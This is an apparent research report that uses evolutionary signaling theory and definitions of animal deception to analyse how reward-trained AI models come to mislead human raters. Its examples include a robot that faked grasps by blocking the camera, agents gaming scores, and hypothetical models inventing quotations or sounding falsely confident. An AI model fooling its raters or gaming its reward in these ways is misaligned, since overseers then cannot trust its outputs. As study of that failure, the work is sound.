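# Deception Without Intent: Evolutionary Signaling Theory as a Model of How AI Outputs Mislead Human Raters

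## Background on rater feedback and animal signals

Evolutionary signaling theory explains how organisms influence one another through colors, calls, scents and displays, and why some of these signals mislead. Most of the organisms it covers have no idea what any other creature believes. Some orchids, which have no brain, resemble female bees closely enough that male bees try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Many AI models now learn from human judgments of their outputs, and this training has also produced behavior that misleads the people judging it, at least once in a system that was almost certainly too simple to intend anything. The theory may therefore help explain how AI models mislead people, though how far it does depends on the details of both the biology and the AI training.

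OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing a new training method, describes an early case in which a simulated robot misled its raters. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to that goal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding something it had not touched. It kept doing this because the raters approved.

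OpenAI's post describes policies that "trick the evaluators", although no part of the system intended to deceive them. One component predicted which clips people would choose, and another produced movements that scored well on that prediction. Neither used the fact that evaluators could form false beliefs about where the hand was.

### How training on ratings works

The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure for simulated robots and Atari games, and the main parts of the procedure have changed little since.

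A policy, a neural network that maps an agent's observations to actions, starts out acting more or less at random. The software cuts short clips from this behavior and shows a rater two of them. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". If the answer is "can't tell", the software discards the pair.

The recorded choices then train a second network, the reward model. It gives a number to every moment of behavior, and the sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's predicted reward, R. The two sums yield a prediction of what the rater will choose:

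P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point for the first clip makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to predict the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

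A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy so that actions with a high predicted reward become more likely. Raters see new clips of the updated policy's behavior, and their answers refine the reward model as training continues.

Training uses a reward model because human attention is limited. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the reward model scored nearly everything it did, and people never saw most of it.

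OpenAI later applied the same procedure to language, with raters comparing two texts instead of two clips. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a language model writes candidate summaries, people compare them two at a time, and their choices train a reward model that is used to improve the language model.

### Where approval and correctness come apart

Training optimizes the policy against the reward model and fits the reward model to the raters' judgments. No part of this loop measures whether the task was done. Training can therefore go wrong in two places, which call for different remedies.

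The reward model may mispredict raters' judgments. Christiano and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in the game Pong by training a reward model only on comparisons gathered at the start. These comparisons came from a program with access to the true score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting comparisons throughout training guards against this, because the new behavior appears in the clips being compared and is rated lower.

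In the robot hand case, the reward model had, as far as anyone can tell, predicted the raters' judgments correctly, but the raters were wrong. More comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed the error. Christiano and colleagues allow for human mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, but this would not have helped. Random errors go in both directions and cancel out, whereas raters who all look through the same camera err in the same direction, and their shared error is indistinguishable from a preference in the data.

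*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, attributes the false grasp to that single camera angle. It adds that the robot never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle an object. The false grasp presumably won out because putting the claw between the camera and the object is easier than closing it around the object. If raters approve of both, the reward model scores both alike, and the policy will tend to settle on whichever it finds first. OpenAI's fix is consistent with the camera explanation, since it left the learning algorithm unchanged and added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

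Raters in the published experiments had a narrow view of the agent's behavior. They watched clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The instructions told them to judge only what they witnessed in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. The robotics tasks were also changed to suit what raters could see. The standard versions penalize a robot for using large torques, which strain its joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque is not directly visible to a human supervisor. That was a sensible choice for their experiment, but it also illustrates that ratings cannot discourage faults hidden from the raters.

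The evidence that raters are misled by too little time is weaker than the evidence that they are misled by a restricted view. The best evidence is from the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. The robot hand is a case of restricted view, and a rater with ten minutes and the same camera might not have done better. Ratings can also be a better guide than the real score. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score by a comparable algorithm.

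Dharna and colleagues group the hand with agents that ran up a score while neglecting the task, like the boat in a racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law does not distinguish between kinds of measure, but a human rater, unlike a game score, can see, has expectations, and might grow suspicious. Biologists have studied targets of that sort for decades.

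### Senders, receivers, signals and cues

Wasps sting, and their black and yellow bands warn birds off. Hoverflies are harmless but have similar bands, so birds that avoid wasps avoid them too. Biologists call the hoverfly the mimic and the wasp the model, but we use "model species" throughout this report to avoid confusion with AI models. The bird is the receiver because it responds to the pattern, and both insects are senders because they carry it.

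The hoverfly's bands are a signal in a narrower sense than the everyday one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) gives the most widely accepted definition, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A signal is an act or structure that changes the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. The bands meet all three conditions, although the birds' response evolved because of wasps.

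A cue also informs a receiver, but it did not evolve to do so. *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann, 2013) describes a sound that contains both a signal and a cue. The rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to ward off predators, which makes it a signal. But a warm snake rattles at a faster click rate than a cold one, and is also more agile and dangerous. California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake's rattle. The click rate is a cue because it helps the squirrels but did not evolve to do so.

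Cues matter here because signals often start out as cues. In *The evolution of communication*, Scott-Phillips argues that a signal needs both an action that evolved to cause a reaction and a reaction that evolved to answer the action, and that the two are unlikely to appear together. If the reaction comes first, the action is a cue, which senders can later exploit. If the action comes first, it is coercion, because it evolved to affect the receiver but the receiver's response did not evolve to answer it.

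The robot hand fits the first route rather well. People know from a lifetime of watching hands that when a hand covers an object and stays there, it is usually holding it. Before training, that overlap on the screen was a cue, a by-product of real grasping. Training then reinforced the overlap because raters approved of it, which made it a signal if "evolved" in the definition can include "reinforced". A real grasp corresponds to the wasp, a false grasp to the hoverfly, and the rater to the bird. The fit is imperfect because wasps and hoverflies are separate species with separate fates, whereas one policy can produce both real and false grasps. The reward model is also a second receiver. Its response to outputs directly changes the policy, although it learned that response from the raters.

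None of this requires an intelligent sender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes signaling games, which are mathematical models where a sender observes the state of the world and a receiver, who cannot observe it, acts on the sender's signal. It reports that with two states, two signals, two actions and shared interests, evolving populations arrive at a working code without intelligence on either side. This result concerns honest communication. Whether a misleading signal sent without intent counts as deception depends on how deception is defined, which needs separate treatment.

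### Communication as information and as manipulation

Biologists have long disagreed about what signals are for. The older and still standard view is that they convey information. A female firefly can learn from a male's light pulse where he is, what species he belongs to and that he is ready to mate. Stegmann shows how to quantify this information, using invented figures for red deer. Suppose a stag's rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. On hearing frequent roars, the stag can lower his estimate of the chance that his rival is weak from 50% to about 6%. Bluffing would make the roars less informative. If weak stags roared frequently 40% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 33%. If they did so 80% of the time, as strong stags do, it would stay at 50% and the roars would give the listener no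 information about his rival's strength.

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked this view in 1978. They defined communication as one animal, the actor, doing something that selection appears to have shaped to affect the sense organs of another, the reactor, so that the reactor's behavior changes to the actor's advantage. Their definition does not require the signal to convey information or benefit the reactor.

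Dan Sperber, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), judged this view too extreme. He thought the same of the opposite view, which he found in the philosopher Thomas Reid, that people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. By then the two biologists had already revised their view. In *Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins 1984), they added the receiver's side, which they called mind-reading. An animal mind-reads when it uses telltale signs to predict what another animal will do. The term is misleading, since this involves no thoughts about thoughts.

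Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates the argument with two dogs. One dog sees the other bare its teeth, which usually comes before a bite, and runs. Once dogs respond this way, a dog can gain by baring its teeth even if it has neither the strength nor the inclination to attack. Selection then favors dogs that are harder to scare, and later more elaborate threats that add growling and bristling. Where both parties gain from the response, Krebs and Dawkins instead expected faint signals that take little effort to produce, which they called "conspiratorial whispers".

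Krebs and Dawkins write that a receiver's skill at reading signs, or mind-reading, gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They add that manipulation can evolve without mind-reading, but that mind-reading commonly comes first and creates the opening for it. This order is useful for understanding AI training because raters are mind-readers in this sense. They can seldom check the work itself, so they judge it by signs that usually accompany good work. The better those signs predict raters' approval, the more training can increase approval by producing them.

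The manipulation view has a weakness, however, which Noble exposed by building the models that Krebs and Dawkins had not. In his simulations, signaling evolved only when it benefited both parties, and in the simpler of his models the arms race of ever costlier signals never began. This was because receivers could stop responding, and animals that lose on average by responding to a signal will evolve to ignore it. Noble did find that signals became less costly as the two sides' interests aligned, so he kept a modified version of the theory.

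Raters are less free than animals to ignore a signal. Christiano and colleagues asked theirs to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum, and a rater who approves a false grasp loses nothing. This is one reason not to apply conclusions about birds and dogs directly to AI models. The comparison also depends on three related questions. The first is whether training on ratings counts as selection in the sense the theory needs, given that a policy has no offspring. The second is whether misleading outputs become less effective as they spread, as a hoverfly's bands would if birds met far more hoverflies than wasps. The third is whether raters learn to resist misleading outputs at all, given that their mistakes do them no harm.

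## What makes a signal deceptive when nobody intends to deceive

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing that person to have a false belief. Under this definition, an orchid cannot deceive a bee, and the robot that only seemed to hold an object did not deceive its raters. Deleting "intentionally" would admit these cases, but it would also make the definition include honest mistakes. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, describes fork-tailed drongos, birds that give alarm calls when there is no danger and steal the food that frightened meerkats leave behind. A drongo that mistook a branch for a hawk would give the same call, cause the same panic and perhaps get the same meal, but it would not be deceiving the meerkats. Among people, intention distinguishes deception from mistakes, so a definition that covers drongos needs some other way to distinguish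 them.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis say that any definition of deception should exclude signals that mislead by accident. They also think that defining deception as causing a false belief is too narrow, even for people. A big bet in poker may make an opponent doubtful enough to fold without convincing him that the bettor has a strong hand. Most definitions of animal deception therefore refer to probabilities instead of beliefs, and to benefits or functions instead of intentions.

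### Misleading signals that benefit the sender

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition of deception without intent in 2010. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of any other state. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures the benefit against what the sender would have got if the receiver had known the true state. The probabilities are the objective chances of each state given the signals that have reached the receiver, and need not be anyone's beliefs, so the definition can apply to bacteria.

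Fallis and Lewis test the definition on one of Skyrms's own games, retold as a story about an imaginary species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and a male must choose where to mate without knowing which type he has met. Each cell below gives the female's payoff first, then the male's.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
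| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females give one call and aquatic females give another. A male that hears the first call does best to go to the beach, which is worth 8 to him whether the female is terrestrial or amphibious. Under Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female deceives him with this call because it raises the chance that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, and she gains while he loses. She gets 10 and he gets 8, but if he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10.

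Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift one cup and find nothing, so the chance that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those increases is for a wrong cup, yet you have learned something and nobody has misled you. The probabilities shift exactly as they do in the mating game, so the call does not mislead the male either, though it leaves him partly ignorant.

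They propose instead that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Some calls in the same game are still misleading under this definition. Suppose 7/9 of terrestrial females give the first call and 2/9 the second, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have a third call of their own. When an amphibious female gives the first call, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 22%. He still goes to the beach, and she still gets 10. Neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone, which is a good explanation for why the misleading call persists.

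Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's measure of benefit. In a second game, an amphibious female that passes for terrestrial gets 4 and would have got nothing if the male had known the truth, so by Skyrms's measure she benefits. But a different call, which carries no information, would get her 12, and the calls that amphibious females give earn 4.5 on average. Under the replicator equation, a call's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, so the misleading call becomes rarer. If a female gives it, that may well be an accident. In a third game, the female gets 5 by misleading the male and would have got 10 if he had known her type, so Skyrms's definition does not count her call as deceptive. But the misleading call spreads, because her only other call earns 2.

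The same point applies to training on ratings. Approval explains why a model produces a misleading output only if that output earned more approval than the alternatives the model produced during training.

Skyrms thought it made little difference whether the definition of deception included a loss to the receiver. Fallis and Lewis leave it out because people tell white lies for the listener's good, and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why senders send the signal.

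### The firefly problem

Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* are the standard example in this literature. A female *Photuris* answers the flashes of a male *Photinus*, a different genus, with the light pattern of a *Photinus* female. The male comes down to mate and she eats him. Skyrms thought it obvious that this is deception, and biologists agree, but definitions of deception are surprisingly hard to reconcile with that judgment.

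The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains the difficulty with invented figures. Suppose a firefly enters an area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. Before any predator copies the mating signal, a flash means that a mate is certainly there. When the first predators copy it, their prey still respond as before. The flash, read by its old meaning, lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to zero when one is present, which is as misleading as a signal can be.

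Once the prey have adapted, their responses fit the new facts. If mates and predators both always flash, a flash rules out only the empty area. It raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and doubles the probability of a predator to 1/3. This matches the case of the third cup. Fallis and Lewis conclude that an established *Photuris* signal is sneaky but not deceptive.

Few biologists would follow them, and accuracy is an unreliable guide anyway. A comment under the essay describes a seeker looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point the opposite way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks away from the object. The lie has improved the seeker's probabilities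 by the logarithmic rule, which considers only the probability of the truth. It has made them worse by the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors over all four directions, because that total rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Birch had complained that such rules often disagree in realistic cases and that field biologists could hardly apply them. Choosing between the two rules would not help with the standard example, because the established firefly signal is not misleading by either one.

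Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) they offer a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. Their original verdict is still instructive because it follows from the assumption that a signal means whatever its current use makes probable. Under that assumption, if everyone adjusts to the liars, a lie becomes a true statement that the speaker is either honest or lying.

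### Exploiting a response that evolved for something else

Birch avoids the problem by asking why the receiver responds at all. A signal that a sender gives in situation X is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- Sending the signal in X elicits some behavior in the receiver.
- The receiver behaves this way because the behavior is beneficial in some other situation, X′, and the signal makes X′ more probable. Any benefit of the behavior in X is not part of the explanation.
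- The sender gives the signal in X as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behavior that can pass from one generation to the next.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's response in X.

A *Photinus* male descends toward a flash because doing so has led males to mates. Descending toward predators has never helped a male, however many predators there are, so a predator's flash stays deceptive even after the prey have adjusted. By contrast, an animal may use one call for two situations because it has no separate call for one of them. If the response to the call is useful in both situations, both help explain the response and neither use is deceptive.

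These conditions don't require the receiver to lose, and in one of Birch's examples it probably gains. Adult pied babblers, birds of the southern African savannah, give a "purr call" when they bring food to nestlings. The nestlings learn to associate the call with food, and they learn faster if researchers play recordings of it at every feeding. They are more likely to beg at the call when they are hungry. Once the young have left the nest, adults also give the purr call just after an alarm call, with no food to offer, and the fledglings move toward the adult and away from the predator. They come because the call has meant food, and coming may save their lives. This is the only non-human case of helpful deception that Birch found persuasive, but one case is enough to count against any definition of deception that requires harm.

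Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues more radically that it is a mistake to judge signals one at a time. Sender and receiver together build a channel that turns states of the world into actions, and both care about how the whole channel performs. In the mating game above, Martínez constructs a channel exactly halfway between the best one for females and the best one for males. Females average about 7.3 and males about 9.3 out of a possible 10. One of the channel's signals sends the male to the beach and lowers the probability that the female giving it is amphibious from 33% to 30%. When an amphibious female gives this signal, it is therefore evidence against the truth, and she gains by it. That makes the signal deceptive under Skyrms's definition and misleading by the accuracy rules that Fallis and Lewis favor, even though the channel as a whole is an even compromise between the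 two sides.

This is a good reason not to equate deception with exploitation, but a weaker reason to stop calling the signal deceptive. People can agree to a fair arrangement in which some statements mislead, as poker players do. Martínez also concedes that no equilibrium of the game reaches the halfway channel, so a designer might impose it, but we wouldn't expect selection to maintain it. Raters and AI models do work within a designed arrangement, which may serve people well overall and still reward particular outputs for misleading them.

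### Deception as a function

In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) proposed that a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state. A trait's function is the effect for which it was selected, so misinforming by accident doesn't count as deception. The mistaken drongo's call, for example, isn't deceptive because its function is to warn, though it failed to do so.

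Birch pointed out that the difficulty lay in the word "misinformative". If it means causing a false belief, then nobody can deceive an insect, since insects presumably have no beliefs. If it means raising the probability of something untrue, as in Skyrms's definition, then every useful but ambiguous signal is deceptive again. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, proposed a revised definition. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause, by partly copying some original, the same representational state in the receiver that the original would cause, but with false content. A representational state here is any inner state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. The original can be an animal, a branch or a sincere remark, and it need not actually exist. One caterpillar, for example, deters predators by looking like a snake without resembling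 any particular species.

The definitions give these verdicts on four standard cases:

| Case | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis (first account) | Birch | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established *Photuris* signal | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Stick insect resembling a branch | Covers signals only | Covers signals only | Covers signals only | Deceptive |
| Viceroy butterfly resembling a monarch | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
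| True statement meant to be disbelieved | Deceptive if systematic | Deceptive while it works | Deceptive only as part of a strategy | Deceptive |

A stick insect sends no signal, but its shape has the function of making predators mistake it for a branch. Artiga and Paternotte take this as evidence that deception is broader than signaling, whereas Birch deliberately leaves fixed camouflage aside.

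Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees a viceroy cannot tell which it has found, so the resemblance raises the probability of a monarch. But a bird that could tell them apart would still avoid both. The viceroy therefore gains nothing by Skyrms's measure, and the bird's response is useful in both situations, which meets Birch's condition. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the resemblance hides part of the truth but does not have the function of producing a falsehood.

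In the last case, the double bluff, someone who knows that you distrust her tells you, truthfully, that a road is very dangerous, and you conclude that it is safe. A definition that required a false signal would miss this. Artiga and Paternotte instead require a false state in the receiver, and the remark arguably copies an ordinary lie from a known liar. A single double bluff fails Birch's third condition because it isn't part of an inherited or learned pattern. Excluding it seems right for behavioral ecology but would be odd for human conversation.

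To cover this many cases, the definition needs a theory of what an insect's inner states represent. Artiga and Paternotte do not choose one, and they consider their definition compatible with many. One option is a theory in which representations, too, have functions. On this theory, a state in a male firefly represents a female of his species if its function is to occur when such a female is there. The state keeps that content even when predators are common, which would explain why the established *Photuris* signal still produces a false state. Readers who doubt that fireflies represent anything will prefer Birch's version, which leads to the same conclusion without assuming that they do.

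### People who deceive without meaning to

If function can replace intention for fireflies, it may also do so for people. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that human behavior is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whatever the person intended. The argument depends on distinguishing a behavior's result from its function. For the *Photuris* female, the result is a meal, which she gets by misleading the male, without knowing that this is how it works.

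In one of Krstić's human examples, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna, a poisonous plant extract, to dilate their pupils because large pupils were considered beautiful. Later research found that pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, and Krstić suggests that the women looked attractive because they looked aroused. If so, the practice worked by creating a false impression that the women could not have intended, since they did not know about the effect. Krstić calls such behavior deceptive but not deceitful, and reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead. A father who tells his son that the keys are on the desk, wrongly believing that they are, is neither deceptive nor deceitful.

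The example depends on a psychological hypothesis that could be wrong. If people simply like large pupils, then belladonna misled nobody about arousal and Krstić's verdict fails. A practice that gets a good result and also causes a false belief is deceptive only if the false belief produces the result. According to the preface of *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić first planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation and changed his mind partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's paper. Manipulation can work without any false belief, as flattery does on people who know it is flattery.

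### Three outputs from an AI model

We can apply these definitions to AI outputs with three imaginary cases, assuming that reinforcement in training can confer functions much as natural selection does.

In the first example, a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers 1931 instead of 1913 because several pages in its training text had swapped the digits. No rater rewarded the model for making people believe wrong dates. The user now has a false belief, and the developer may benefit if she likes the quick reply, but the answer is an error rather than deception under every functional definition, as with the father's remark about the keys.

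In the second case, the model adds a striking but invented quotation from the engineer who built the bridge. During training, raters gave higher scores to answers with apt quotations and had no time to look them up, so the model's real and invented quotations earned the same approval. The invented ones are partial copies of real quotations, and raters approved of them because they took them for real. Artiga and Paternotte's definition fits well, even though nobody had ever said those words, because a copy needs no actual original. Birch's conditions fit too. People trust quotations because real ones are informative, and invented ones exploit that trust.

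The quotations would not be deceptive if the raters had known they were invented and liked them anyway, as they might in a short story, because their approval would not have depended on a false belief. An experimenter could check whether approval depends on such a belief by telling some raters which quotations are false. If their approval drops sharply, it had depended on their being misled.

In the third case, the model states everything in the same confident tone. Suppose nine out of ten of its answers are correct. If raters know this, the tone doesn't change how much they trust an answer, because a signal sent in every situation carries no information about which situation holds. Neither Skyrms nor Fallis and Lewis would find misinformation in it. But raters bring habits from ordinary conversation, where people who sound sure usually know more than people who hedge, so they will tend to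 trust the wrong answers too much.

The definitions that classify the quotation the same way differ on the tone. Under Birch's conditions, the tone is deceptive when it accompanies a wrong answer, provided that approval of such answers helped maintain the tone. Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires the tone to have the function of causing a false state. If training reinforced the tone mainly on correct answers, its function is arguably only to make people believe the answer, and a false belief is then a failure of some other part of the system.

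Whether a model's confident tone has the function of misleading raters depends largely on what counts as one trait. If nothing inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it cannot, it has a single disposition to sound confident, with a single history of reward. But the model may make that distinction internally, and may once have hedged when it was unsure, until raters marked hedging down and training removed it. Sounding confident when unsure is then a separate disposition, which training reinforced in exactly the cases where it made raters too confident in the answer. The case that this disposition has the function of misleading is much stronger, but only examining the model and its training could show whether the disposition exists.

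A single output generally gets its function from the disposition that produced it. The sentence with the invented quotation is new, so no rater can have rewarded it before. Raters rewarded a tendency to produce sentences like it, and the sentence gets its function from that tendency, as one flash gets its function from the light pattern of *Photuris*. Artiga and Paternotte allow that a single human utterance can get its function from the speaker's intention instead, but this cannot apply to a sender without intentions.

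Nobody can therefore tell from the text alone whether an output is functionally deceptive. If a model trained only to predict text, without any rater scores, invented the same quotation word for word, that would be an error rather than functional deception.

### A definition written for AI

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, bases its definition of AI deception on the same biological tradition. It sets intention aside and defines a signal as deceptive when the receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to what the receiver has come to believe, and that belief is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief". The receiver's belief need not be false.

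The third condition is puzzling because it requires the sender to have beliefs about the matter, which functional accounts were meant to avoid. The definition does not strictly contradict itself, since a belief is not an intention. But it is unclear what the robot believed about the object beneath its hand, or whether it believed anything, and the same is true of *Photuris*. If neither has a belief that conflicts with the receiver's, the definition excludes the two clearest cases of deception without intent, which it was designed to include.

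The condition also gives odd results when the sender does have beliefs. Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that the bridge opened in 1931, but answers 1913 because raters preferred that date. The user gets the correct date, yet under the definition the model has deceived her. Now suppose raters share a popular medical myth and reward answers that confirm it, until the model represents the myth as true. Its answers keep people in error, and it produces them because people approve. But its belief matches theirs, so the third condition fails and the definition does not count this as deception. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues instead require the receiver to act on "objectively false beliefs", which would give the right result in both cases.

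The definition improves if the third condition requires that the receiver's belief be false and that training reinforced the signal because it produces false beliefs. Chen and colleagues come close to this with three observable signs of deception: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time, and experiments show that it works through the receiver's beliefs. Researchers can look for all three without first determining what a model believes.

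The survey uses these signs to separate deception from hallucination, the usual term for AI output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its sources. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fabrication: those that only fill a gap in the model's information, those that happen to please a user, and those that recur reliably because they win trust. They count only the third kind as deception. They take a similar view of the idea that language models produce "bullshit," in the philosophical sense of speech indifferent to the truth. Such speech becomes deception, in their sense, once false output consistently brings a benefit.

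This division is sensible, but the categories can overlap. "Hallucination" describes what is wrong with an output, and "functional deception" describes why a model keeps producing it, so the invented quotation can be both. The survey recommends better data and calibration for hallucination, and adversarial testing and causal analysis for deception. The model that invented the quotation might need both remedies. Better data would give it more real quotations to draw on, but while raters cannot tell real quotations from invented ones, their ratings will not favor the real ones.

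## Whether training on ratings works like natural selection

Natural selection can act on a policy, even though a policy has no offspring, because selection needs only variants whose shares change according to how well each one does. For a language model, the variants are the possible answers to a question, and their shares are their probabilities. Training on ratings makes the highly rated answers more probable. In the simplest case, the replicator equation describes this change exactly. Real training differs from that case in several ways, some of which help misleading outputs spread and some of which hinder them.

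### A population of possible outputs

Suppose a policy responds to a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of outputs. It stores a number for each output, the logit y, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(yₙ))

Only differences between logits matter. An output becomes more probable when its logit rises faster than the average logit, and its probability grows in proportion to its current size. Let rᵢ be the reward for output i and r̄ the policy's average reward. If training raises every logit at a rate equal to its output's reward, the probabilities change as follows:

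dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and rewards in place of payoffs.

Whether training moves the logits this way depends on how step size is defined. Gradient ascent changes a policy in the direction that raises the average reward fastest for a step of a given size. For the ordinary gradient, that size is how far the logits move, and for the natural gradient, it is how much the output probabilities change. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the natural gradient gives the replicator equation, while the ordinary gradient gives something that only resembles it.

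Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple form of trial-and-error learning can approximate natural selection, a result set out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). A learner tries an action and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. It then moves the action's probability a fraction of the way toward 1 and shrinks all other probabilities by the same fraction. The fraction is the payoff times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, an action that had a probability of 5% and earned 0.9 would rise to about 13.6%. As the steps get smaller, the learner's behavior approaches the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. The theorem does not cover the unlimited long run, but it shows that a single learner can follow the same path as an evolving population.

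### Rare outputs grow slowly

Gradient ascent on a policy's average reward, known as the policy gradient, raises each logit at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The extra factor pᵢ appears because an output with a probability of 5% comes up in only one sample in twenty, so training rarely changes its logit. A given rise in the logit also adds little to a small probability, so rarity slows growth twice. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) derived this factor and removed it by changing one line of the algorithm, which restores the replicator equation. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) had earlier shown that gradient ascent applied directly to the probabilities, without logits, weights all outputs equally. The three rules respond to the same differences in reward and differ only in how much weight they give an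 output's current probability.

Suppose there are two outputs, the higher-reward one has share p, and the reward gap is d. Then p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)d under the replicator equation and 2p²(1 − p)²d under the policy gradient. If one misleading output starts at 5% and another at 0.5%, the rarer one takes 1.8 times as long to reach 50% under the replicator equation and 8.4 times as long under the policy gradient. A misleading output that a model very rarely produces may therefore not become common before training ends, even if raters would score it highly.

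The same factor protects whatever is already common. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. A policy-gradient learner soon almost stops playing tails, so it is slow to return to tails after the opponent switches. If raters began to see through a misleading output after it had become dominant, honest alternatives would recover slowly because the model would rarely try them.

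Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when several outputs tie for the highest reward, the policy gradient increases the lead of whichever was most common at the start, for as long as worse outputs remain. In the case of the robot that only appeared to grasp, suppose false grasps make up 10% of its early attempts and real ones 2%. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. By the time everything else has fallen to 1%, false grasps outnumber real ones by more than 100 to 1. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would still be 5 to 1.

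### From 5% to 51%

RLHF for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has departed from another. Training then aims to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

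At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. This requires rᵢ − β log(pᵢ / pᵢʳᵉᶠ) to be the same for every output, where pᵢʳᵉᶠ is the output's probability under the reference policy. Solving for pᵢ gives a formula that *EXACT* (2026) derives in full:

pᵢ = pᵢʳᵉᶠ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the replicator equation with constant rewards and no penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares grows at a steady rate, rᵢ − rⱼ. After a time t, each share equals its starting share times exp(rᵢt), divided by a number that makes the total 1. If selection starts from the reference policy, this formula at t = 1/β is identical to the formula for the best policy under the penalty, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) corresponds to a longer period of selection.

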